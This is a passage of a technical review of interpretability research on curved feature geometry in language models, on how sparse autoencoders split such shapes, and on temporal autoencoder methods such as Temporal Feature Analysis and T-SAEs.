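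The predicted shapes closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in large language models. The month circle remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to recover the order. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months recovered the circle, but adding number words did not.

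Word2vec does no calendar arithmetic, yet it produces the circle. Finding a circle is therefore very weak evidence that a network calculates with it.

### The case that the circles are compression

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, arguing that an ordered circle can consist entirely of one-dimensional features, packed together because they are correlated.

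Small autoencoders were trained to compress lists of which words appear in a chunk of Wikipedia text. The vocabulary has 10,000 words, and the main month experiment compresses each list to 1,000 dimensions. Each word is a yes-or-no feature with its own direction, and the only task is to rebuild the list. The months still formed a circle in calendar order, and "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they occur with.

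In the toy models of superposition described earlier, overlap between directions was noise that the network had to filter out. When features are correlated, overlap can help. For example, twelve months can be represented by directions arranged around a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. If the months' strengths follow a smooth yearly wave, each month's own direction supplies one sixth of its reconstruction, and its overlaps with the other eleven supply the rest. The directions have a total squared length of 2, compared with 12 if each month had a direction of length 1. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours the smaller total.

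Compression also explains when the circle disappears. In an artificial dataset with twelve features correlated in a cycle, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to the others. In the Wikipedia models, the month circle also disappeared as the number of dimensions grew, while Roman numerals stayed in order up to a higher number of dimensions.

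Packing correlated features explains why the seven weekday clusters that Gupta and colleagues found were in calendar order, which ordinary packing did not. I think the compression account is now the more convincing one for weekdays and months, even though Prieto and colleagues demonstrated it only in small autoencoders.

They do not claim that every shape arises this way. They also describe value-coding features, quantities that a linear readout can recover, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. A network may represent such quantities because it needs them for a calculation. They trained a small network to say where one US city lies relative to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only these coordinates,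 and to 22% when they deleted them. They found a similar result for sines and cosines in a network trained on modular addition, which was 94% accurate with only those features and 3% accurate without them.

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two cases apart by checking whether the arrangement of features matches how often they occur together. No pair of cities or numbers appeared more than once in their data, so co-occurrence could not have produced those shapes. The check is less useful for months in a language model, because months co-occur in a cycle and calendar arithmetic is also cyclic, so both explanations predict the same circle.

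### What a curved layout makes possible

Even if the training text produces a shape, later layers can still learn to use it. As Yocum and colleagues argued in 2025, the layout of a concept determines which functions of it a linear readout can compute. The earlier curve through *z*, *z*² and *z*³ is one example, and the circle is another.

On a plain circle of months, any linear readout is a weighted sum of one cosine and one sine, plus a constant. A readout that is high for March must be equally low for September, on the opposite side, so no linear readout can pick out both equinox months. A readout aimed at April also responds 87% as strongly to March and May. Adding waves of equal strength with periods of six and four months reduces this to 46% and lets a linear readout pick out March and September together. The ripples that Karkada and colleagues derive from text statistics are waves of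 this kind.

Feucht and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama. When they switched off the two neurons for the circle with period 2, which separates odd-numbered months from even-numbered ones, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours.

### Telling use from by-product

An experiment that swaps one value for another can show that a network uses the information in a subspace. To show that the network uses the shape, the experiment also has to rule out that the network just looks up each value as a separate label.

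One way to tell is to test whether the order of the numbers matters. Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting their helix, and the shuffled version had no causal effect. They also fitted the helix on 80% of the numbers and used it to patch in the other 20%, where it still beat the principal components. A table of separate labels would have no entries for those held-out numbers. Steering along a fitted curve extends this test to whole paths between values.

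The shape must also be present where the calculation happens, and the month circle in Llama was not. Ideally, researchers then also find weights that act on position along the shape, as the rotating heads in Claude do.

A model's errors can also be evidence of how it computes. When GPT-J gave a wrong number as the answer to a sum, it was off by exactly 10 in more than 70% of cases. We would expect this if it reads the circle with period 10 accurately and the coarser code less accurately, though a model that stored tens and units separately could make the same mistakes.

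Deleting a shape may not settle whether a network computes with it, because the effect can depend on the inputs tested. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), deleting a helix of character counts at layer 5 had little effect on line breaking at narrower widths, but the errors grew as the lines got wider. A test on narrow lines alone would have suggested that the helix was a by-product.

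A better-formed shape does not guarantee better behaviour, either. In the same work, training a model to match an ideal helix left it with an average line-breaking error of 7.3 characters. Training it on the task itself reduced the error to 4.6, even though its activations matched the helix less well.

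## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a curved concept?

Researchers have to find a shape before they can test whether a network uses it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most popular tool for finding concepts without labels. They are biased towards sums of directions, but they can still rebuild a curve accurately because any point on a curve is such a sum. However, an SAE may spread the curve over dozens of features, and a researcher who reads those features one at a time would have no reason to suspect a curve.

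### Where each feature can fire

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design can only isolate concepts arranged in a certain way. The argument is about the nonlinear function at the end of the encoder, which determines which features fire. The basic SAE uses ReLU, which keeps only positive values. JumpReLU keeps only values above a learned threshold, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest positive values.

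ReLU and TopK both replace the list of values with the nearest allowed list. For ReLU, a list is allowed if it has no negative numbers. For TopK, it must also have at most *k* non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines two steps of this kind.

The autoencoder's activation function determines each feature's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the feature fires. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With TopK, it is a set of wedges that meet at a single point, because a feature's rank depends only on the activation's direction from that point.

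To isolate a concept, a feature has to fire on that concept's activations and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs can therefore only isolate concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest, and TopK SAEs can only isolate concepts that differ in direction. TopK SAEs also use the same number of features for every input, which may be too many for a simple concept and too few for a complicated one.

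A sparse autoencoder, like a linear probe, has no difficulty with twelve months on a circle. It has problems when concepts also differ in magnitude. In one test, Hindupur and colleagues placed six clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the centre. Each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the outer three, so any half of the plane that contains it also contains an outer cluster.

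Each feature received an F1 score for how well it detected each cluster. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 for an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 for an inner one. TopK features did fairly poorly on both.

### Distances instead of directions

Hindupur and colleagues designed the sparsemax distance encoder, or SpaDE, to avoid both limits. Each feature has a reference point wᵢ in activation space, and its strength depends on the squared distance between that point and the activation *h*:

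xᵢ = max(0, τ − λ‖h − wᵢ‖²)

Training sets λ, and the encoder computes τ for each activation so that the strengths add up to 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the nearest reference points are at squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 2. Then τ is 0.9, the first two features fire at 0.7 and 0.3, and the third does not fire. If λ were 3, only the first would fire. The number of active features can therefore differ between activations, and each feature fires only in a patch around its reference point.

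SpaDE's best features scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. All four designs reconstructed the points about equally well when enough features could fire, so reconstruction error did little to reveal that some of them had missed concepts.

A second test used five clusters, each with 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's spread only when *k* exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs used more features for the larger clusters.

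The advantage also appeared in real networks, though fairly simple ones. In a two-layer transformer trained on artificial English-like sentences, SpaDE's best features identified parts of speech perfectly. In the image model DINOv2, they were the best detectors for all ten classes of photograph tested, and they detected a few classes perfectly, such as French horns and gas pumps.

These scores describe only the best few features of each SAE. More importantly, the concepts tested are mutually exclusive, since each word in the artificial sentences has one part of speech and each photograph has one class. Activations in a language model usually represent several concepts at once, and SpaDE performs poorly on such activations.

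### Several shapes in one activation

Bhalla and colleagues model this situation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

h = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + f₃(m₃) + …

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold *i*, and the function fᵢ maps it into activation space. Only a few of the manifolds contribute to any one activation. The model is close to the revised superposition hypothesis of Engels and colleagues, but it also requires each contribution to lie on a smooth low-dimensional shape. If every shape is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the model to make their questions precise and do not claim that networks satisfy it.

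Suppose each activation contains one of seven weekdays and one of ten colours. A dictionary of directions can describe them with 17 features, one for each day and one for each colour. SpaDE compares reference points with the whole activation, so it needs a separate point for each combination, such as "Monday and blue" or "Monday and red", up to 70 in total. Averaging reference points doesn't help much either, because the point halfway between "Monday and blue" and "Thursday and red" lies inside both the weekday circle and the colour circle instead of on them.

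Bhalla and colleagues prove a version of this for two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces. If the second manifold's contribution always has at least a certain size, every reference point that fits the combined data must be about that far from the first manifold. SpaDE also did worse in practice, explaining about 62% of the variance in activations from Llama 3.1 8B, while the direction-based SAEs in the same study explained at least 84%. SpaDE shows that the encoder's geometry matters, but it does not seem to be a suitable replacement for standard SAEs on language models.

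### Three ways to cover a circle

Direction-based SAEs can represent a manifold in three ways, according to Bhalla and colleagues. Take a circle of months with radius 1:

- Shattering: twelve features each cover their own 30-degree arc, so only one fires at a time. Moving around the circle switches one feature off and the next one on.
- Compact capture: two perpendicular directions act as axes for the plane, and both are in use almost everywhere on the circle. (SAE strengths cannot be negative, so a real SAE would also need a constant offset or some extra directions.)
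- Dilution: 24 features each cover a 90-degree arc, so about six fire at any point. Neighbouring features fire together, while those on opposite sides never do.

All three can rebuild the circle well. Compact capture is the easiest to interpret, because the same small group of features is active for every month and their strengths give the month's position on the circle. Shattering at least gives each feature a clear meaning. In dilution, each feature covers a blurred stretch of the curve that overlaps with the stretches covered by several other features.

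The training objective can favour shattering. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a single circle and found that the SAEs divided it into smaller arcs as the dictionary grew. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of features. This makes sense because one direction in the middle of a 30-degree arc misses the ends by 0.26 times the radius, and halving the arc roughly halves that error without making any more features fire.

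### When compact capture is possible

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when an SAE can achieve compact capture. Suppose the manifold lies in a *k*-dimensional subspace spanned by some *k* directions in the dictionary. Suppose also that the dictionary is incoherent, meaning that the absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions is below 1/(2k − 1). Then, if the SAE reconstructs the manifold with a small error, those *k* directions alone can reconstruct every point on it with an error of similar size.

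For a circle, *k* is 2, so all cosine similarities must be below 1/3, meaning any two directions are at least 71 degrees apart. The requirement is stricter for more complicated shapes. The curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs about six dimensions, so the limit is 1/11, or 85 degrees.

We can't infer much from the theorem about what trained SAEs do. Its proof replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, a slower procedure that repeatedly picks the direction that best matches what is left to explain. The proof also allows negative strengths. An SAE that has finely divided even one curve will also break the incoherence condition, because neighbouring features point in nearly the same direction. With twelve features around a circle, the cosine similarity between neighbours is already 0.87.

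### A test with known shapes

To see which of the three outcomes occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight types of shape: circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, rescaled all 48 to the same average size, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make each activation, they randomly chose four of these shapes, picked a random point from each, and added the four points together with a little noise.

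They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million of these activations, with *k* between 3 and 25. To measure compact capture, they chose the few features whose directions best fit a given shape, switched off the rest, and checked how much of the shape's contribution the SAE could still reconstruct.

At the smallest *k*, the SAEs shattered the shapes. Compact capture worked best at a *k* of about 4, and at higher values the SAEs moved into dilution. A peak near 4 is a little odd, since four of these shapes should together need ten or eleven directions on average. Another measure, based on which features fire together, separated the shapes most cleanly at a *k* of about 8 to 16.

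The outcome depends on the number of active features, and the best number depends on how many dimensions the active shapes need. Nobody knows how many that is for a language model. The artificial space was also not very crowded, since the 48 shapes together need only about as many dimensions as it has.

### What happens in Llama

For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on the 4,096-dimensional activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The designs were standard ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK applies its limit on active features to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others, and Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the main analysis used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

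Bhalla and colleagues then collected activations for concepts such as temperature, age, colour, weekday and year, using templates like "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside". For each concept, they repeated the test with a limited number of features. Reconstruction kept improving as they raised the limit, well past the number of dimensions that the concept's shape occupies. The SAEs had not found a compact group of features for these shapes, so the researchers conclude that the SAEs were in the dilution regime.

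The individual features fit this description. On the curve of years, most SAEs had some features that fired for years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a short account of the same work, describes two features that fire at opposite ends of the temperature curve, one labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other about extreme heat.

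This is good evidence that SAEs use more features than they need for these concepts. It is less certain how many of the extra features are due to curvature. The researchers knew exactly what each shape contributed to an activation in the artificial data but not in Llama, so some of the extra features in Llama may represent other things that vary between the prompts.

Splitting a concept into local features isn't always a mistake, either. If the weekdays are seven separate clusters, as Gupta and colleagues found, one feature per day would describe them accurately and leave out only their order. Splitting loses more for temperature or age, where intermediate values are meaningful.

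### Misleading labels

Researchers usually interpret an SAE feature using a label, which another language model writes after reading text that activates the feature. In Goodfire's example of how these labels can mislead, one curve in a language model's activations orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from perfect rhymes such as "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor rhymes such as "wire".

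The SAE rebuilds this curve from 23 features, and none of their labels mentions rhyme. Most are about particular strings of letters, such as words that begin with "Hor", words that contain "Port", or the word "Corporate" in headings. Others appear to have nothing to do with the curve, including:

- human evolutionary history
- names for the parties in legal opinions
- boundaries between HTML tags
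- the sides of triangles.

A feature's label can accurately describe the texts where the feature fires most strongly and still leave out its role on the curve, where it may fire more weakly. Someone who searched the labels for "rhyme" would find nothing and might conclude that the model has no concept of rhyme.

The example doesn't show that the model uses this curve for rhyming, though, because Goodfire plots the curve but reports no edits along it. The curve might reflect spelling as much as sound, since so many of the labels are about the letters "or".

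### Putting the pieces back together

If a shape is spread over many features, we may be able to recover it by identifying the features that represent it. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions, but there is no general reason why this should work. Under compact capture, the directions for one shape can be almost perpendicular. When each feature covers a different part of a circle, features on opposite sides point in opposite directions.

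Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they fire. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature *i* fires on a given input and −1 if it doesn't. The model gives each pattern of firing a probability

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ aᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ )

where the second sum runs over all pairs of features. The number aᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features *i* and *j* tend to fire together and negative if they tend to avoid each other, once the model has taken every other feature into account. For example, features for "January" and "ski" might fire together only because both accompany a feature for "snow". They would then be correlated, but their coupling would be zero. This correction only works for causes that have their own features.

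The signs of the couplings differ between the three outcomes:

| Outcome | Features per shape | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | About as many as the shape's subspace has dimensions | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Many more | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many more | A mixture |

A strong negative coupling is therefore evidence that two features belong to the same shape. Two unrelated features may also rarely fire together, but no more rarely than we would expect from how often each one fires. The full procedure has five steps:

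1. Run text through the model and the SAE, and record which features fire on each token.
2. Fit the couplings by finding the values that best predict whether each feature fires from what all the others do.
3. Group features that have strong couplings with one another, whatever the sign.
4. Apply PCA to the strengths in each group, and keep the group if a few components account for most of the spread.
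5. Project the original activations onto the subspace that the group's directions span, and plot the result.

Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, and tested whether five measures of similarity would group them correctly. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires given that another does) separated the three groups most clearly. Similarity between the features' directions and correlation between their strengths both failed to group them correctly.

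This test is very small, with only nine features, all chosen with the help of labels. It is decent evidence against relying on similar directions, but it gives no clear reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which is much simpler to calculate. The case for the Ising model is mainly theoretical.

On a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, the full procedure recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using labels. It also found a new shape that seems to represent the amount of uncertainty or measurement error in a scientific context, though nobody has yet tested whether the model uses it. Finding unexpected shapes is the main reason to want an unsupervised method.

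The procedure is least reliable in the dilution regime, which is where Llama's SAEs were. Compact capture and shattering both produce clear groups, but in dilution the mixture of positive and negative couplings blurs the boundaries between groups. Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure "a workaround, not a solution", and Goodfire is developing new autoencoders designed to find manifolds directly.

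### Does geometry explain why SAEs have disappointed?

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn quite different features. Steering with a single feature often works poorly, and in some studies that Hindupur and colleagues cite, prompting controlled the model better. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved representations can explain both problems, as well as the misleading labels.

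The instability arises because there are many equally good ways to divide up a curve. The first arc on a circle can start anywhere, so two training runs may produce different arcs. When Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs, individual features matched poorly, but firing patterns along a known manifold matched well.

This is what their explanation predicts, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two SAEs that reconstruct the same curve accurately must both preserve most of its shape, whatever caused their features to differ. A better test would check whether features on known manifolds change more between training runs than features that represent one-dimensional concepts.

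The argument is plausible for steering, but Bhalla and colleagues didn't test it directly. In the diluted circle of months, moving from January to July means switching about six features off and six others on. Raising just one of the July features leaves the January ones active, so the activation moves towards the empty centre of the circle.

Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama between neighbouring centroids. As they moved the activation along the temperature curve, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly. This shows that the subspace affects the output, but they did not compare these edits with steering a single feature or editing a whole group of features. Single features sometimes steer well, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did, so the explanation can at most cover concepts with several dimensions.

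Curvature might also explain why SAEs miss rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues model training as assigning each additional feature to whatever reduces the loss most, which can mean dividing a common manifold more finely instead of learning a rare concept. In one simulation with a single, very common manifold, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts because nearly all the other features went to the manifold.

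They don't claim that this happens in real SAEs. When they trained SAEs on points whose distance from the centre also varied, the loss stopped improving after only a few features, probably because each ReLU feature has a half-plane as its receptive field. A boundary that cuts off a 52-degree arc at radius 1 cuts off a 127-degree arc at radius 2 and misses radius 0.5 entirely, so no single feature can cover the same narrow range of angles at every radius. The weekday and month circles in language models also vary in radius, which should limit how finely an SAE divides them. Bhalla and colleagues describe diluted shapes as often using about ten times as many features as they have dimensions, which is wasteful but far fewer than the millions in the simulation.

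## What changes when a method assumes that meaning unfolds over time?

A standard SAE encodes the activation for each token separately, even though the meaning of a text builds up over many tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this amounts to a false assumption about language, in addition to what SAEs assume about shape within one activation. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that follows from the earlier text and a part that is new. (The conference version by Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) renames the method "Temporal SAE", which is also the name of a different method discussed below.)

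### The assumption inside the sparsity penalty

We can read SAE training as Bayesian inference. Given an activation *h*, Bayes' rule looks for the strengths *x* that best balance how well *x* explains *h* against how plausible *x* was before anyone saw *h*. That earlier plausibility is the prior, P(x). In logarithms,

−log P(x | h) = −log P(h | x) − log P(x) + constant

If reconstruction errors follow a bell curve, −log P(h | x) is proportional to the squared error. The sparsity penalty takes the place of −log P(x), so a penalty of λR(x) corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−λR(x)). In the basic SAE, R(x) is the sum of the strengths.

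For a text of *T* tokens, the SAE's loss adds up *T* separate penalties, which is the same as multiplying *T* priors:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) ∝ exp(−λR(x₁)) · exp(−λR(x₂)) · … · exp(−λR(x_T))

This is the formula for independent draws from one fixed distribution. Independence means that a feature for "the sea" is no more likely to fire on a token if it fired on the one before. The fixed distribution means that representing an activation late in a text should take about as many features as representing an early one. Lubana and colleagues derive the same kind of prior for JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs.

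An SAE's prior is only an expectation, so the SAE can still fire one feature on twenty tokens in a row if the activations require it. TopK's fixed budget of features per token is a stricter limit, though BatchTopK can still use more features late in a text.

Any *k* features can only rebuild a flat *k*-dimensional patch. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if the activations around some point vary in more than *k* independent ways, an accurate SAE limited to *k* active features has to switch to different features between nearby points, and its codes no longer show that the points were close.

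### How activations change over a text

Lubana and colleagues compared these assumptions with activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on ordinary text.

They first estimated how many dimensions the activations use at each position. They took the activations at the same position in many different texts, scaled them to length 1, and computed

dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between two texts)

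If the activations pointed equally often along *k* perpendicular directions, two activations would share a direction with probability 1/k, and the formula would give *k*. In both models, the estimate rose steadily with position. Shuffling the tokens' activations within each text kept it nearly constant.

The measurement shows that texts become more different from one another as they go on. Lubana and colleagues conclude that later activations contain more concepts, which doesn't quite follow. Suppose every activation contains exactly one concept, drawn from 10 possibilities early in a text and from 100 later. The estimate would rise from 10 to 100, but one feature per token would still be enough. The measurement is therefore weaker evidence against a fixed budget than an increase in concepts per activation would be.

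The evidence against independence is better. If the statistics were fixed, the average similarity between two activations in a text would depend only on how far apart they are. In both models, it also depended on where in the text they occurred. The best combination of the previous 500 activations also accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current one, while 500 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would account for about 22%. A stricter comparison would use 500 activations from an unrelated text, since activations tend to share some directions whatever the topic.

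*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern for individual SAE features. After a feature fires, some signal along its direction remains in the activations for later tokens. Adding a correction based on the features that fired earlier improved the SAE's reconstruction, and this benefit disappeared when the activations were shuffled.

### How Temporal Feature Analysis works

Let *D* be the matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions. For the activation hₜ at token *t*, the method has five steps:

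1. Encode the current activation and all the earlier ones: uₛ = ReLU(Dᵀhₛ), for every *s* up to *t*.
2. Use an attention layer to compare uₜ with each earlier code, and combine the earlier codes in a weighted average. The result is the predictable code, pₜ = f(u₁, …, uₜ₋₁; uₜ).
3. Subtract the predictable part from the activation, leaving rₜ = hₜ − Dpₜ.
4. Encode the remainder as a standard SAE would: nₜ = σ(Dᵀrₜ), where σ is TopK or BatchTopK. This is the novel code.
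5. Train everything together to minimise the average of ‖hₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)‖² + λR(nₜ) over all tokens.

The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code, so the method assumes independence between tokens only for what is left after the prediction. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that even this assumption may be false.

"Predictable" is also slightly misleading, because the current activation hₜ helps to choose which earlier tokens to average. The method finds the part of hₜ that can be reconstructed from earlier tokens once hₜ is known, rather than forecasting hₜ from the past alone.

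As an idealised example, suppose that each word in the sentence "Whales dive very deep" is one token, and that each activation contains the current word and the topic "the sea", each at strength 1.

| Token | Activation | Predictable part | Novel part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales | whales + sea | nothing | whales + sea |
| dive | dive + sea | sea | dive |
| very | very + sea | sea | very |
| deep | deep + sea | sea | deep |

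At "very", an equal average of the two earlier activations contains "sea" at strength 1 but "whales" and "dive" at ½ each. Averaging keeps what the tokens share and weakens what is specific to each. The table shows the case where the attention layer has learned to filter out the token-specific parts.

After the first token, the novel part needs only one feature. A standard SAE limited to one feature would have to drop either the topic or the word, unless it learned a separate direction for each combination of the two. If the next sentence were about tax law, that topic would start in the novel part and then move to the predictable part.

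### Reconstruction

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and trained three standard SAEs on the same data. They also trained a version of the method with only the predictable part. The table gives the normalised squared error, where lower is better.

| Method | Stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
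| TopK SAE | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.154 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.149 |
| Predictable part only | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.152 |

The full method is about as accurate as the best SAEs, but its predictable code has no limit on active features, which makes the result less impressive. That code still uses few independent directions. About 2,000 dictionary entries contribute to it, but their combined activity has an effective dimension of only 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the novel code.

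The predictable part makes up 74–80% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11–17% of the variance by itself, while the novel part explains 64–66%. A component that barely changes from one activation to another would produce this pattern, because it adds length but little variance. In the earlier test, context could explain up to 80% of the variance, so the novel part probably still contains much of what context could explain.

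### Slow information and story events

To test whether the predictable and novel codes separate slow information from fast, Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the activations for short stories into slow and fast components, with the cutoff at patterns that repeat about every 20 tokens. They then measured how closely the similarities between tokens in each code matched those in each component, where 1 is a perfect match. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow component and 0.18 for the fast one, while the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. The standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 for the slow component and 0.54 for the fast one, so they contain some of both.

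This result follows partly from the method's design, because any weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly. A running average of an ordinary SAE's codes would also change slowly, so it would be a more informative baseline than the SAEs' codes for single tokens.

The experiment on story events is more convincing because it tests whether the predictable code changes at the right moments. GPT-5 wrote 50 short stories with abrupt changes of event, such as from a girl looking at the stars to her friend typing code, and labelled where each event began. The measure was the cosine similarity between tokens' codes after subtracting the average code. For the predictable code, it averaged about 0.56 within an event and close to zero across events, according to the figures in the 2026 version. TopK and BatchTopK codes averaged only 0.12 to 0.13 within an event, and ReLU codes about 0.3. The standard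 SAEs tended to group tokens by word instead, for example putting every "and" together.

Lubana and colleagues also plotted the path that each code takes through a story. In one story, the predictable code's path had a tortuosity (a measure of how much a curve winds) of 2.8, while the SAEs' paths had tortuosities of at least 86.9. The raw activations' path also wound heavily, with a tortuosity of 76.9, so the SAEs had not broken up a smooth path. The path is smooth only after the fast information is removed.

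The same contrast appeared in 1,000 chat conversations with the version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, even though the researchers had trained their tools only on the base model. Only the predictable code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

The split works less well in some models and layers than in others. In Llama, the novel part often came to dominate during training until Lubana and colleagues switched it from TopK to BatchTopK. At layer 26 of Llama, about four fifths of the way through, the predictable part never became dominant. They suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next token, in which case standard SAEs may suit those layers better.

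### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads readers towards the wrong grammatical reading. In "The old man the boat", most people first read "the old man" as a phrase, but "man" is the verb. When Lubana and colleagues clustered the tokens by their predictable codes, "man" joined "the boat", as the correct reading requires. Clustering by standard SAE codes tended to group "man" with "the old" instead.

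For a larger test, GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers averaged the codes for the subject, verb and object, and measured their similarity. They reasoned that a code that keeps both readings open should give similar scores for both kinds of sentence, with the verb closer to the object than to the subject.

The two methods differed mainly in the similarity between verb and subject for one kind of sentence, which was 0.47 in the predictable code and 0.05 in the BatchTopK SAE. For the other kind, it was 0.44 in both. The similarity between verb and object differed less. For the first and second kinds of sentence, it was 0.85 and 0.79 in the predictable code, and 0.77 for both in the BatchTopK SAE.

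This is weak evidence that the predictable code captures grammar. A code that ignored grammar and blended neighbouring tokens could also give stable scores. The model also processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't depend on "the boat", and the code at that token can't contain a corrected reading.

### Getting slow features from the training loss

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) look for the same slow information without changing the encoder. (This is a different paper from the 2026 study of concept manifolds by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues.) Their T-SAE reads one token at a time, like any SAE, but its training loss favors keeping some features similar from one token to the next.

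The first 20% of the dictionary holds "high-level" features and the rest holds "low-level" ones. The high-level features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the full dictionary must then reconstruct it better. A third term in the loss compares neighbouring tokens. Let zᵢ be the high-level strengths for a token from text *i*, and zᵢ′ those for the token before it. With cosine similarity *s*, the loss for that token is

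−log( exp(s(zᵢ, zᵢ′)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ′)) )

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch. (The full term adds a mirror image that starts from the earlier token.) The denominator stops the features from simply being constant. In a batch of two texts, constant features have a similarity of 1 with everything, which gives a loss of 0.69. Features with a similarity of 0.9 to the same text and 0.1 to the other give 0.37.

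Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. In Gemma, the T-SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE and one percentage point less than a BatchTopK SAE. On a measure of how sharply features change between tokens, its high-level features scored 0.10 and its low-level features 0.15, while the corresponding groups in the Matryoshka SAE scored 0.15 and 0.12. The average over all features hardly changed, so the extra loss mainly sorts features by how sharply they change. Probes on the T-SAE's features were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and about as good at identifying parts of speech.

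The slow part of a T-SAE is a sparse set of features that researchers can label one by one, whereas the slow part in Temporal Feature Analysis is a dense code. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses this property of T-SAEs to follow reasoning features across generated tokens.

The T-SAE's timescale depends on which tokens the loss compares. When Bhalla and colleagues paired each token in Pythia with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, probes got 11 points better at identifying which question a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech. Temporal Feature Analysis can instead learn which earlier tokens matter.

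*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that Bhalla and colleagues associate smooth features with meaning and the rest with grammar. This association is only roughly right, because the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning in one token, and a text's formatting may stay the same for pages.

### Do the slow parts help with control?

Both papers test interventions, but Lubana and colleagues test them only on a small artificial task. They assigned random words to the nine squares of a 3 × 3 grid and gave Gemma a 500-token walk between neighbouring squares. From the walk alone, the model learned to predict words from neighbouring squares, and its activations formed a map of the grid. The predictable code reproduced this map clearly, and the other codes only partly.

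The researchers then moved the last token's code to the position of a different word on the map and checked whether the model predicted that word's neighbours. Editing the predictable code worked for four of the nine words. Two of those four also responded to edits of the novel code, and essentially none responded to edits of standard SAE codes. This suggests that the model uses something in the predictable code, but the edits failed for five of the nine words, so they don't provide reliable control.

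In a more practical test, Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma with 30 T-SAE features, such as "medical case reports", at nine strengths from 10 to 15,000. Llama 3.3 70B graded whether the output contained the concept and whether it was coherent. The T-SAE gave a better trade-off between concept and coherence than either of two Matryoshka SAEs, one of which was publicly available. At high strengths, the Matryoshka features often made the model repeat tokens, while the T-SAE features still produced readable text on the right subject.

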